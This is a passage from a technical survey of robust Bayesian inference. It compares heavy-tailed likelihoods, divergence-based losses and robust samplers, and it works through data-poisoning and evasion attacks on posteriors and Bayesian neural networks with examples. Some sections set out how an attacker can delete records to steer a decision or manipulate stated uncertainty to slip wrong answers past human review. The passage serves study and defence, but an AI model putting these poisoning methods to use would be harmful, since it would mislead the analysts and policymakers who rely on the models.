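But the width of this posterior is arbitrary until she chooses η. The scale of a log-likelihood is fixed because a density must integrate to one, but |x − θ| and 2|x − θ| are equally good losses for estimating a median. On 100 clean measurements with η = 1, the first gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.11 and the second 0.08, while the standard deviation of the sample median is 0.125. Setting η = H/J, where H is now the average curvature of the loss and J is the variance of its slope, gives η = 0.80 for the first loss and a posterior standard deviation of 0.125, which matches the sample median's.

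### Heavy-tailed likelihoods

The older Bayesian remedy keeps the likelihood and changes the model, usually by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, whose tails fall off as a power of the distance. With four degrees of freedom and scale 1, a point at distance u pulls the estimate with force 5u/(4 + u²). This force peaks at 1.25 when u = 2 and then declines slowly. At a distance of 10 it is still 0.48, so the ten corrupted measurements move the estimate to 0.07. Because the t distribution has a probability density, the analyst needs no theory beyond Bayes' rule.

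Jewson cites work on linear regression that found the tails of the t-distribution too light to ignore outliers and proposed a normal distribution with heavier "log-Pareto" tails. In *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026) show that t can do badly when there are many outliers. They simulated a regression with 1,000 observations and raised 40% of the responses by six noise standard deviations. On clean test data, where a perfect fit has an error of 1, the error was 2.60 for the normal model and 2.32 for t with four degrees of freedom. This is probably because a t model with an unknown scale can widen until it covers both the clean and the shifted responses.

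### The β-divergence

Other losses come from replacing KL with a divergence that is less sensitive to improbable observations. The β-divergence, also called the density power divergence, leads to the loss

$$\ell_\beta(\theta,x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,p_\theta(x)^\beta + \frac{1}{1+\beta}\int p_\theta(y)^{1+\beta}\,dy$$

with β > 0. (Fujisawa and colleagues write γ for this exponent.) The first term rewards parameters that make the observation probable. The second stops the analyst from earning that reward with a density that is very tall and narrow. As β goes to zero, the loss approaches −log p, apart from a constant.

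Unlike −log p, this loss stays bounded at observations the model considers nearly impossible, because −p^β/β never rises above zero.

For the normal model with variance 1, the integral doesn't depend on θ, so the analyst can drop it. Up to a constant factor, the pull of a point at distance u is

$$\psi(u) = u\,e^{-\beta u^2/2}$$

which is the pull under the normal likelihood, u, times a weight. The estimate is then a weighted average of the data, with weights that depend on the estimate itself. With β = 0.5, a point 10 units away has weight e⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻¹¹. The ten corrupted measurements have no visible effect, and the posterior is centred at 0.00.

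The analyst can no longer use her flat prior on the whole line, though. The loss is bounded, so e^(−Σℓ) levels off at a positive value as θ goes to infinity, and the posterior would have infinite total weight. A prior that is flat between −20 and 20 fixes this.

### An attacker who knows the loss

An adversary who knows that the analyst uses β = 0.5 will put all ten points 1.41 above the final estimate instead of at 10. This maximizes ψ(u), which reaches 0.858 at u = 1/√β ≈ 1.41.

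To find that place, the analyst (or the attacker) balances the pulls. If the estimate is at θ, an average clean point pulls it back towards 0 with force

$$\theta\,(1+\beta)^{-3/2}\,e^{-\beta\theta^2/(2(1+\beta))} \approx 0.544\,\theta$$

and the estimate rests where ninety of these match ten pulls of 0.858:

$$90 \times 0.544\,\theta \approx 10 \times 0.858, \qquad \theta \approx 0.18$$

The corrupted points are then at about 1.59, and about one in nine clean measurements lies at least that far from 0. The error is slightly larger than the 0.14 that no estimator can avoid.

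The table below gives the results of the same calculation for other losses. The clean-data column shows how many extra measurements the analyst needs to match the accuracy of the plain average when no data are corrupted.

| Loss | Extra clean data needed | Estimate, ten points at 10 | Most damaging distance | Estimate, ten points there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal log-likelihood | none | 1.00 | no limit | unlimited |
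| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 8% | 0.07 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.1 | 1% | 0.01 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 19% | 0.00 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| β = 1 | 54% | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.19 |

Raising β protects the analyst only up to a point, because it reduces the pull of the corrupted points but also weakens the clean points that hold the estimate in place. For a small corrupted fraction, the worst shift is proportional to (1+β)^(3/2)/√β, which is smallest at β = 0.5. Against an attack at 10, β = 0.1 already works almost perfectly and loses almost no accuracy on clean data. Testing only on such crude outliers would therefore lead the analyst to choose a value that protects her less well against an attacker who has read her code.

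The interval also becomes too narrow as the number of measurements grows. Calibrating the loss on clean data gives a multiplier of η = H/J = 2.44. With that multiplier and the adaptive attack, the posterior for 100 measurements has a standard deviation of 0.12, and its 95% interval, −0.05 to 0.40, contains the true mean. With 10,000 measurements, a tenth of them corrupted in the same way, the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.20. It excludes the true mean once there are more than about 170 measurements.

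No η that stays fixed as n grows can repair this, because the posterior concentrates around 0.18, just as the ordinary posterior concentrates around 1.0. An honest interval would need a half-width of at least 0.14, however large n is.

### Other divergences

The γ-divergence uses the same power of the density but divides by the integral where the β-divergence adds it:

$$\ell_\gamma(\theta,x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\frac{p_\theta(x)^\beta}{\left(\int p_\theta(y)^{1+\beta}dy\right)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}}$$

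For a normal mean with known variance, the integral is constant, so the two losses have the same minimiser. The minimisers differ when the analyst must also estimate the standard deviation. Distant outliers contribute almost nothing to the average of p^β, so they shrink it by a factor of 1 − ε. Under the γ-divergence, this factor multiplies the whole loss and leaves the minimiser unchanged. Under the β-divergence, it changes the balance between the two terms, and the fitted standard deviation is too large. With β = 0.5 and a true standard deviation of 1, the β-divergence estimate is 1.04 when 10% of the data is far away and 1.26 when 40% is. The γ-divergence estimate is 1.00 in both cases.

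The squared Hellinger distance between two densities p and q, ½∫(√p − √q)², never exceeds 1. To use it as a loss, the analyst must first estimate the density that produced the data. Jewson notes that this limits the method to low-dimensional problems, and that the β- and γ-divergences don't require a density estimate.

The maximum mean discrepancy is the largest difference between two distributions in the average of a function, over a class of smooth functions defined by a similarity measure called a kernel. The analyst can compute it by comparing the data with simulated draws from the model, so it works for models whose density she can't write down. In the running example, if the kernel is a normal curve with standard deviation h, the part of the squared discrepancy that depends on θ is a sum of terms −e^(−(x−θ)²/(2(1+h²))), which is the β-divergence loss with β = 1/(1+h²), up to scale.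 With h = 1, β = 0.5, and the same ten points at 1.59 produce the same error of 0.18.

### Samplers built on robust averages

Two further methods keep the log-likelihood and change how the analyst adds it up.

Bhatia and colleagues modify the unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA), a standard method for drawing samples from a posterior. ULA repeatedly moves the current θ a small step in the direction that increases the posterior density and adds random noise. It computes that direction from the average gradient (slope in θ) of the log-likelihood over the observations. Their version, Rob-ULA, replaces this average at every step with a robust estimate of the mean gradient. It is meant to sample from the clean posterior, the one the analyst would have had from the uncorrupted observations alone.

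They prove that, for smooth and strongly concave log-posteriors, the squared Wasserstein distance between the sampler's distribution and the clean posterior falls to a term proportional to ε, up to logarithmic factors. Neither more data nor more steps removes that term. In linear regression, the theorem also requires ε to be smaller when the covariates vary more unevenly across directions, because the adversary can corrupt the covariates too.

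Estimating a normal mean shows how large an error the guarantee permits. The gradients are the differences between θ and the data points, so Rob-ULA amounts to sampling the ordinary posterior with a robust mean in place of the average. In one dimension, the robust mean is computed from the shortest interval that holds a fraction (1 − ε)² of the points, here 81 of the 100. When the ten bad points are at 10, the interval excludes them and the posterior is centred at about 0. If the adversary puts them near 2.4 instead, the shortest interval runs from about −0.8 to 2.4, which includes all ten and excludes the clean points below −0.8. The average inside it is about 0.6. The sampler's standard deviation stays near 0.1, so the posterior's centre is about six standard deviations from the true mean. This weakness is specific to this robust mean, and the median would have done much better in the same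 sampler.

The median-of-means posterior of Minsker and Yao splits the data into blocks, computes the average log-likelihood in each block relative to a fixed reference parameter, and combines the block averages with a smoothed version of Huber's loss. This combined value, multiplied by the number of observations, replaces the log-likelihood. A bad observation can distort only its own block's average.

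In their simulation, they drew 1,000 measurements from a normal distribution with mean −30 and replaced 40 of them with values near 10,000, which moves the plain average to about 371. The robust posterior stayed near −30 as long as there were enough blocks. They also fitted a regression to data on 4,898 wines after replacing ten of the quality scores with values near 1,000, and the estimates remained stable with 31 blocks. They recommend setting the number of blocks to about the square root of the sample size when the analyst knows nothing about the number of outliers.

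That rule fails in the running example. With ten blocks of ten, only about a third of the blocks have no corrupted points. With 50 blocks of two, about 81% are clean, but the median of the block averages is 0.21, a worse estimate than the median of the data. The method is better suited to large samples with few outliers.

Minsker and Yao prove that the posterior's intervals have the right coverage in large samples, but only for data without outliers. With outliers, they bound the error of the posterior's peak but give no result for the posterior's width. They also find that the smoothing matters, because combining the blocks with a plain median often made the posterior lopsided or gave it several peaks, even on clean data.

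### Bounded comparisons

A ρ-posterior scores each parameter by comparing it with its rivals. For a rival θ′, the log-likelihood ratio of an observation is log r, with r = p_θ′(x)/p_θ(x). Baraud and Birgé, who introduced the method, replaced it with

$$\psi(r) = \frac{\sqrt r - 1}{\sqrt r + 1}$$

When r is near 1, 4ψ(r) is almost equal to log r, but it always stays between −4 and 4. Each θ is then scored by its worst comparison with any other parameter value, which takes too much computation to do for every θ. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* replaces the worst case with a smooth average that gives most of the weight to the values that compare best against θ, and approximates the resulting posterior with a normal distribution.

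In the running example, each point at 10 contributes 3.9 in favour of θ = 1 over θ = 0, compared with 9.5 under the log-likelihood. The ten points together contribute 39 and the ninety clean ones about 42 against, so θ = 0 is narrowly preferred. But when θ = 0.4 is compared with θ = 0, the ten points contribute 30 in favour of 0.4 and the clean ones only 7 against, so 0.4 is preferred. When two values of θ are close, their likelihood ratios are close to 1, and the contrast then behaves like the log-likelihood. The bound therefore protects the analyst much better from a large displacement than from a small one.

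The theory has the same limitation. With high probability, the squared Hellinger distance from the source to the model distributions, averaged over the posterior, is at most 104 times the squared distance to the nearest one, plus terms that vanish as n grows. In the running example, the nearest model distribution is at a squared distance of about 0.05, so for large n the bound is about 5, which is uninformative because a squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 1. When the contamination lies far from the model, the bound is informative only if the contamination fraction is below about 2%.

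The experimental results look much better than the bound. In a regression on 200 points with a smooth target curve, a share of the errors came from a distribution of large outliers, at least six noise standard deviations in size. As that share rose from zero to 10%, the squared-error risk of the ρ-posterior rose from 0.07 to 0.14, while the risks of least squares and ordinary Bayes rose from near zero to over 2. In a harder test with 100 observations and ten correlated predictors, least squares had a risk of over 150 at 10% contamination, while the ρ-posterior stayed below 4. On house prices and the ages of abalone, with a tenth of the training labels corrupted, the ρ-posterior was about as good as Huber regression, which is far simpler. These outliers were huge, random and equally likely to be positive or negative, and were not placed by an adversary who knew the method.

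### Inferring how much of the data is bad

All the methods so far protect the estimate without telling the analyst how much of the data is corrupt. Fujisawa and colleagues infer this together with the model. They apply the β-divergence to the scaled density (1 − ε)p_θ, which has total weight less than one, and treat ε as an unknown parameter with its own prior. For a fixed θ, the loss is smallest at

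$$\hat\varepsilon(\theta) = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_\theta(x_i)^\beta}{\int p_\theta(y)^{1+\beta}dy}$$

whenever this lies in the allowed range. On clean data and at the true parameter, the numerator and denominator agree in a large sample. An outlier where the density is tiny adds nothing to the numerator, so the shortfall equals the share of outliers. The γ-divergence cannot do this, because its indifference to the factor 1 − ε makes ε disappear from the loss.

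The analyst does not need to model the outliers. Each draw from the joint posterior determines how many points to flag and ranks the points by how badly they fit. A point's outlier score is the share of draws in which it is flagged.

In their simulated regression, the inferred share tracked the true one up to 40%, where the average estimate was 39.9%. With no contamination, the method still inferred a share of 3.5% in the regression and 6.1% in a second experiment. On three real data sets with a fifth of the training responses corrupted, it reduced the prediction error on average. On the robot-arm kinematics data, the error fell from 0.38 to 0.21 and the outlier scores were almost perfect. On Californian house prices, the average error fell from 1.57 to 0.97, but the results varied greatly between random splits, and the inferred share was 24% when 20% had been altered. Fujisawa and colleagues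 interpret ε as the share of the data that the working model can't accommodate, whether the cause is an attack or a poor model, so the analyst can't tell from ε which of the two she faces.

Their error bound depends on the overlap between the outliers and the model, defined as the average of p_θ^β over the outlier distribution. In the running example with β = 0.5, ten points at 10 have almost no overlap with the model, and the formula gives ε = 0.10. The adaptive attacker's ten points at 1.59 overlap with it a lot. The estimate of the mean is again 0.18, and the inferred share of outliers is 0.03.

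An adversary can also attack the default multiplier on the loss. Fujisawa and colleagues set it from the sample covariance, which isn't robust, though they mention that a robust estimate could replace it. For one quantity and β = 0.5, the multiplier is the fourth root of the sample variance. An adversary who puts ten points at 1,000 can't move the estimate, but he raises the variance from 1 to about 90,000 and the multiplier from 1 to about 17, which makes the posterior about four times narrower.

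### Bayesian updating as a game

There is an argument that ordinary Bayesian updating needs none of this, because it is already a defence against an adversary. Husain and Knoblauch (2022) make it in *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference*, starting from the optimisation problem at the head of this section. Write L(θ) for the total loss on the observed data. A KL divergence is itself the solution of a maximisation,

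$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \max_h\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[h(\theta)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\big[e^{h(\theta)}\big]\Big\}$$

where h ranges over functions of the parameter. Putting this into the problem turns it into a game:

$$\min_q \max_h\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[L(\theta)+h(\theta)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\big[e^{h(\theta)}\big]$$

The analyst chooses her beliefs q, and the adversary adds a penalty h(θ) to the loss L(θ) of each parameter value. A large penalty lowers the adversary's objective more where the prior puts more weight. At equilibrium, h is −L plus a constant, so all parameter values have the same total loss, and the analyst's best choice is the ordinary posterior. Husain and Knoblauch conclude that Bayesian procedures are adversarially robust, and their result also covers generalised posteriors.

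This adversary may change the loss as a function of θ, but not the observations. Changing the data also changes the loss, so every data attack formally corresponds to some h, the clean loss minus the observed one. But the game is defined around the observed loss, which a poisoning attack has already corrupted. In the running example, the game's solution is the posterior centred at 1.0.

The game does give an inequality relating the two losses. For any h, the posterior's expected value of L + h is at most its expected L, plus its KL divergence from the prior, plus the adversary's penalty for choosing h. If h is the clean loss minus the observed loss, then L + h is the clean loss. With loss measured as half the sum of squared distances, h(θ) = 100θ − 495 in the running example. Under a normal prior of standard deviation 10, the penalty is about 500,000, so the inequality guarantees only that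 the expected clean loss is at most about that. The actual expected clean loss is about 100, and an analyst with clean data would have got about 50.

With a guarantee that loose, we can't tell an estimate of 1 from an estimate of 0. The game's penalty depends on how the prior spreads its weight over θ. A data attacker is limited by the number of records he can change, but the game has no term for how many he changed.

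## How deliberate attacks move a Bayesian posterior

The damage an attacker does depends on which records he changes as well as on how many. Before anyone computed the most damaging choices for Bayesian models, Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan studied the related question of how far a posterior can move when the model changes by an amount too small to notice.

### Brittleness

In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) derived the lowest and highest posterior values that Bayesian models can give when they are arbitrarily close, in total variation, to the distribution that generated the data. Some of these models make the largest possible prediction error, however many finite-precision observations the analyst collects. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan call inference brittle when tiny changes to the model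 or prior can move the posterior value of a quantity anywhere in its possible range.

In the running example, suppose the analyst has 100 clean measurements, rounded to two decimals, and a prior that is flat between −20 and 20. Her first measurement is 0.30. Now take a second model that matches hers except that, for every θ below 19.9, it gives zero probability to a reading of 0.30 and spreads that probability over the other readings. No normal curve with variance 1 gives a reading of 0.30 a probability above 0.004, so the two models differ by at most 0.004 in total variation at every θ. Under her model, the posterior is centred at 0. Under the second, every θ below 19.9 has likelihood zero, so the whole posterior lies between 19.9 and 20, even though those values fit the data very badly.

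More data doesn't help, because one impossible reading makes the whole sample impossible. The two models can be even closer if the instrument is more precise. With readings to four decimals, the models differ by at most 0.00004.

This attack does not work on a coin toss, because a model that rules out heads is at distance one half from a fair coin, which is not a small change. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) reports that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but could be generically brittle for continuous quantities and fine discretisations of them.

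*Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2016) extends Hampel's notion of qualitative robustness from estimators to Bayesian posteriors. Because the data are random, the posterior is too, and it has a distribution across repeated samples. Inference is qualitatively robust if small enough changes to the prior and the data source have an arbitrarily small effect on that distribution in large samples. The paper shows that Bayesian inference often isn't robust in this sense, and that the cause is consistency, the ability of a posterior to find the truth given enough data.

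For example, let the true mean be 0 and let two analysts consider only θ = 0 and θ = 1. The first is certain that θ = 1. The second gives θ = 0 a probability of one in a thousand, so their priors are 0.001 apart in total variation. Each clean measurement favours θ = 0 by half a nat on average. After 100 measurements, the second analyst's odds on θ = 0 are about 5 × 10¹⁸ to 1, while the first remains certain that θ = 1. The second analyst can learn only because data can turn a tiny prior probability into near certainty, so an equally small error in her prior can also determine her conclusion. Owhadi and colleagues describe learning and robustness as conflicting requirements. Changes to the prior that are small in KL divergence do no such harm in large samples. The second prior is infinitely far from the first in KL divergence because it gives weight to a value that the first rules out.

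How much this matters in practice is debatable. Owhadi and Scovel worry about computation. Analysts usually draw samples from a posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which converges in total variation at best. They often then use one approximate posterior as the prior for the next batch of data, and no general theorem guarantees that the later posteriors are close to the correct ones.

However, the harmful model above has a hole at a reading that actually occurred, except for the values of θ that are most wrong. Nobody would write down such a model, and there is no particular reason to expect rounding errors to produce one. The theorems prove that bad models exist nearby, which is much weaker than showing that analysts are likely to use them. An adversary would choose the worst case on purpose, but usually has access to the data and not the model.

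### Deleting and copying genuine records

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, leave the model alone and restrict the attacker to the analyst's own records. He may delete a record or repeat it, but he can't invent or alter one. Each record i gets a whole-number weight wᵢ, which is 0 if he deletes it, 1 if he leaves it alone and 2 if he adds a copy. The analyst, who suspects nothing, then computes

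$$\pi_w(\theta \mid x) \propto \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i;\theta)^{w_i}$$

This looks like a tempered posterior with a separate power for each record. The attacker picks a target posterior π_A, the beliefs he would like her to hold, and solves

$$\min_w\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i |w_i - 1| \le B,\quad 0 \le w_i \le L$$

where B is the number of changes he can risk and L limits the copies of any one record. Records that fit her present beliefs better than the target beliefs tend to lose weight, and records that fit the target better tend to gain it.

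The attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood. He must be able to draw samples from the posterior but doesn't need a formula for it. He may not need the true prior either, since the attack picked similar records under two different priors in an experiment by Carreau and colleagues.

In the running example, an attacker with ten changes who wants to lower the estimate can delete the ten largest of 100 clean measurements, which lowers the average from 0 to about −0.20. Deleting the five largest and duplicating the five smallest lowers it to about −0.21. These shifts are far smaller than the shift of 1.00 from ten invented points at 10, because the attacker can only delete or copy existing measurements. A shift of about 0.2 is still nearly two posterior standard deviations.

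Carreau and colleagues tried the attack on the Boston housing data, where the analyst estimates how the price of a home depends on 13 characteristics. Changing about 7% of the 404 records lowered the posterior mean of the coefficient for the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8. With 12% changed, the posterior concentrated near zero. The coefficient for the age of the home hardly moved, because the target posterior left it unchanged.

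One trial randomly assigned 16,560 Mexican businesses to be offered microcredit or not. The posterior mean of the effect on profit was −4.71, with a 95% interval that extended slightly above zero. After changes to 20 data points, 0.12% of the total, the mean was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker would probably have seen the first result as a reason not to expand the programme and the second as a reason to expand it.

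Twenty records can do this only if they are very unusual. If the two groups were about the same size, each changed record must have moved the difference between them by about 0.55, so its profit was about 4,500 units from its group's average. The width of the attacked interval implies a typical spread of about 200. The posterior therefore depended on a few extreme businesses even before the attack. A Student's t likelihood or a bounded loss would have given them little weight, and the attack would probably have moved the posterior much less. But the analyst would then be estimating the effect on a fairly typical business, while the policymaker may want the average effect, including the rare large profits.

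### Steering a decision

A full target posterior commits the attacker to many details he may not care about. Naveiro and colleagues let him name only the posterior averages he wants to change. They replace the KL divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy, and for a suitable kernel the attacker's objective becomes

$$\sum_j \big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_w}[h_j(\theta)] - m_j\big)^2$$

where the h_j are the quantities he cares about and the m_j are the values he wants them to have. The effect of a record's weight on such an average is a covariance,

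$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_w}[h(\theta)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}\big(h(\theta),\, \log p(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

For the mean in the running example, this is the record's distance from the average divided by n. In more complicated models it depends on all the other records, so the ranking of which records are most useful to the attacker changes as the attack goes on.

An attacker who targets only part of the posterior can move that part further, but also shifts the rest more. In a simulated regression with 200 records and two correlated predictors, an attacker who aimed only to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0 succeeded with 100 changes, but the second coefficient went from about −0.8 to 0.7. When the attacker instead tried to match a full target posterior, the first coefficient fell only to about 0.5 and the second stayed near −0.6.

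An attacker can also target the posterior's uncertainty. In the same regression, the best attacks raised the posterior variance of the first coefficient from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28, while keeping its posterior mean within about 0.15 of the clean value. This required changing half the sample, but it means that an attacker could make a clear finding look inconclusive without changing the estimate much.

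A Bayesian decision-maker chooses the action with the highest posterior expected utility, so the attacker's preferred action is chosen if its expected advantage over every other action is positive. These advantages are posterior averages, so the attacker can shift them as he would any other posterior average.

Naveiro and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. A regulator must decide whether to require work costing 2,000 on a new home in Lake County. On the clean data, the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so she requires the work. An attacker who deletes seven homes from the data, none of them in Lake County, lowers that figure to about 1,976, so she no longer requires the work.

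The attacker can do this from outside the county because the model is hierarchical and estimates each county's radon level partly from the other counties. The deletions lowered the predicted level in Lake County and narrowed the predicted spread between homes. The narrower spread matters because high readings account for a large part of the expected cost. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was already close, but six deletions did not change it.

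They attack only ordinary posteriors and test none of the tempered, coarsened or robust-loss versions. They leave defences against poisoning to future work.

### Why genuine records are hard to detect

Without such tests, the running example gives some idea of what a robust method could do. Suppose again that the attacker deletes the ten largest of 100 clean measurements. The average is now −0.20, the median −0.13, and the estimate from the β-divergence loss with β = 0.5 about −0.14. That loss almost completely removed the effect of ten points at 10, but here it removes less than a third of the damage, because the harm comes from missing measurements and there are no distant ones to discount.

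A spectral filter does no better, because it is designed to detect points that add variance. After the deletion, the largest value is about 1.3 and the variance has dropped to 0.71, so the sample has fewer extreme values than a clean one. An analyst who knows that the variance should be 1 might notice that it is about two standard errors too low, but one who has to estimate the variance won't notice the deletion that way.

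Coarsening does better in this case. Deleting a fraction ε of a distribution changes it by log(1/(1−ε)) nats, whichever part the attacker deletes. Deleting a tenth changes it by 0.105 nats, compared with 4.7 for the ten points at 10. With 10,000 measurements and the 1,000 largest deleted, the ordinary 95% interval runs from −0.22 to −0.17 and excludes the true mean. The coarsened interval with α = 50 runs from −0.47 to 0.08 and includes the true mean, although the estimate itself is no better.

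Copies are much easier to detect than deletions, at least when the data are precise enough that two records should almost never match exactly. But Carreau and colleagues point out that real data sets often contain genuine duplicates, so removing every repeat loses valid data. The attack also works with deletions alone.

The deleted records need not look unusual either. Naveiro and colleagues attacked a regression on 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse, where soil that floods often tends to contain more zinc. The attacker, who might be a property developer, wants to hide that link. Deleting 20 samples lowered the posterior mean of the flooding coefficient from 0.42 to 0.05 and moved its 95% interval from (0.18, 0.66) to (−0.21, 0.30). The deleted sites were spread along the river, and only some of them flooded often. Only eight were among the 20 sites that individually gave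 the flooding effect the most support. Deleting those top 20 sites instead left the interval above zero, at (0.05, 0.48).

An analyst can run the same computation on her own data to find out how few deletions would overturn her conclusion. The radon regulator would learn that her decision depends on seven homes. To learn whether someone has already deleted others, she would need information from outside the data, such as the surveyors' own count of the homes they visited.

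### Attacks on predictions

Many researchers hoped that Bayesian neural networks would resist evasion attacks. Such a network makes predictions by averaging over many networks drawn from the posterior distribution over its weights. An input altered to mislead one network might not mislead the others, and their disagreement would show up as uncertainty. In 2018 Gal and Smith published sufficient conditions for idealised models to have no adversarial examples, and *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) examined the same question.

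Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested the claim that Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust to adversarial attacks. They used relatively simple attacks on three tasks: predicting labels, using the network's uncertainty to detect altered inputs, and detecting inputs of a kind the network was not trained on. Networks trained with the best approximate methods were highly susceptible, and so were those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. That method needs far more computation but usually gives the closest available approximation to the exact posterior, so crude approximation probably doesn't explain the failures by itself. They also identified conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers that reported inherent robustness. Their result doesn't contradict robustness theorems about idealised models, but it does mean that a real network can't be assumed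 safe because it is Bayesian.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, give a general account that covers regression as well as classification. Their attacker can have either of two aims. In the first, he moves one summary of the posterior predictive distribution, such as its mean, towards a value G*:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x',D}[g(x',y)] - G^*\,\big\|^2$$

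Here x is the clean input, x′ the altered one, D the training data and g the function whose average he wants to change. In the second, he chooses a whole distribution π_A(y) and makes the prediction resemble it:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x',D)\big)$$

Under the second aim, the attacker sets the stated uncertainty as well as the prediction. In the basic version he knows the model, the prior and the posterior, and, as with poisoning, samples from the posterior are enough to compute the attack.

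One test case is simple enough to work out by hand. The response depends on two predictors with coefficients −1 and 2, the noise has variance 1, and the analyst fits the model to 700 observations. Moving an input by a distance r can change the predicted mean by up to 2.24r. If the input is at the origin, where the correct prediction is 0, an attacker can change the prediction to 3 by moving the input about 1.34 units. The predictive variance is roughly 1 + ‖x′‖²/700, so it stays at 1.00. The prediction is then wrong by three standard deviations, but the analyst sees the usual narrow interval. To double the variance, the attacker would have to move the input about 26 units from the origin.

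The uncertainty in this linear model is hard to attack because it barely depends on the input. In classification it can depend heavily on the input, and Arce and colleagues report that their attacks on uncertainty were notably effective there. If a system refers uncertain cases to a human, an attacker can lower the stated uncertainty to get a wrong answer through without review, or raise it to send reviewers more ordinary cases than they can handle.

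## Attacks that a limit on the corrupted fraction does not describe

An evasion attacker who alters every input, even slightly, has corrupted all of the data, so a guarantee that allows for 10% corruption does not cover the attack. A limit on the fraction is also of little use when a few hundred bad records among millions have an effect that does not show up in any average. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, argue that the analyst should explicitly model the specific structure of attacks, whereas methods such as coarsening mostly bypass that structure by relaxing the likelihood.

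### Moving every observation a little

Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, study an adversary who may change every observation, but only slightly. Hospitals unintentionally cause this kind of change when they photograph tissue samples in slightly different ways. Every image shifts a little, and none becomes an outlier.

To limit such changes, they use the Wasserstein distance. A coupling, as before, is a way of generating a clean observation X and a corrupted one X′ together. For a clean source P and a corrupted source P′, the Wasserstein-2 distance is

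$$W_2(P, P') = \min_{\text{couplings}} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|X - X'\|^2}$$

the root-mean-square distance that the data must move under the best coupling. Wasserstein-1 uses the plain average distance. Under Wasserstein contamination, the data may come from any source within distance r of the model. Total variation contamination limits how often X′ may differ from X, and Wasserstein contamination limits how far.

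Chao and Dobriban consider adversaries of different strengths. The weakest adds the same constant to every observation, and the strongest can coordinate his changes across the whole sample. For the mean of n measurements with variance σ², the smallest worst-case mean squared errors that any estimator can guarantee against these two are

$$r^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(r + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\right)^2$$

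The plain average achieves both, for every r. With 100 measurements of variance 1 and r = 0.1, the typical error is 0.14 against the constant shift and 0.20 against the coordinated one. The worst coordinated attack adds the clean average's error to every measurement. If the clean average is 0.1 too high, the adversary adds 0.1 to each measurement, and the error doubles to 0.2.

The average does well because it cannot move further than the points do. An adversary who uses the same budget on ten points can move each by 0.32, but this shifts the average by only 0.03.

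The median has no such protection. Suppose that in a large clean sample the adversary moves all the measurements between 0 and 0.42, about 16% of the data, up to 0.42. The root-mean-square movement over the whole sample is again about 0.1, but the median rises to about 0.42. This error is about four times the largest shift that the same adversary can cause in the average, even though the median was the best defence when a tenth of the data could take any value.

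The order of the distance also matters when the analyst uses it to fit a model. With ten points at 10, the Wasserstein-1 fit gave a mean of 0.14. Jacobs and colleagues show that the normal model nearest in Wasserstein-2 distance has the same mean as the contaminated data, which is 1.0 here. So Wasserstein-2 describes small movements reasonably well, but fitting with it gives no protection against outliers.

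Other estimation problems behave similarly. Chao and Dobriban prove that least squares is exactly optimal for prediction in linear regression when the adversary moves the responses. Liu and Loh (2021), in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, earlier built estimators from generative adversarial networks and proved them optimal in many scenarios. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) studies density estimation, where moving the data leaves the best achievable error rate and the right amount of smoothing unchanged until r passes a threshold that shrinks as the sample grows. For a one-dimensional density with bounded slope and 10,000 observations, the threshold is about 0.0005 in Wasserstein-2 distance, ignoring constants.

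### Small movements in many dimensions

When a single measurement has normal noise, a small shift changes its distribution only slightly in total variation. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives a total variation distance of only 0.04, so methods designed for a small corrupted fraction still offer some protection.

This stops being true when each input consists of many numbers. Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers, each with standard deviation 1, and the attacker moves each one up or down by 0.03. Nobody would notice so small a change in any one number. But the input as a whole moves a distance of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3, and the total variation distance between clean and altered inputs is 0.87, which is beyond the breakdown point of any sensible estimator. If a classifier adds up the numbers with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, its score has standard deviation 1 on clean inputs, and an attacker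 who matches the changes to the signs of the weights moves the score by 3.

A limit on r describes this attacker accurately, but the limit alone doesn't protect the analyst. The average is safe because it moves no further than the data. A neural network's output can change much faster than its input in some directions, and an evasion attacker looks for those directions. Chao and Dobriban's theorem concerns estimates computed from many altered observations, so it doesn't cover a prediction at a single altered input.

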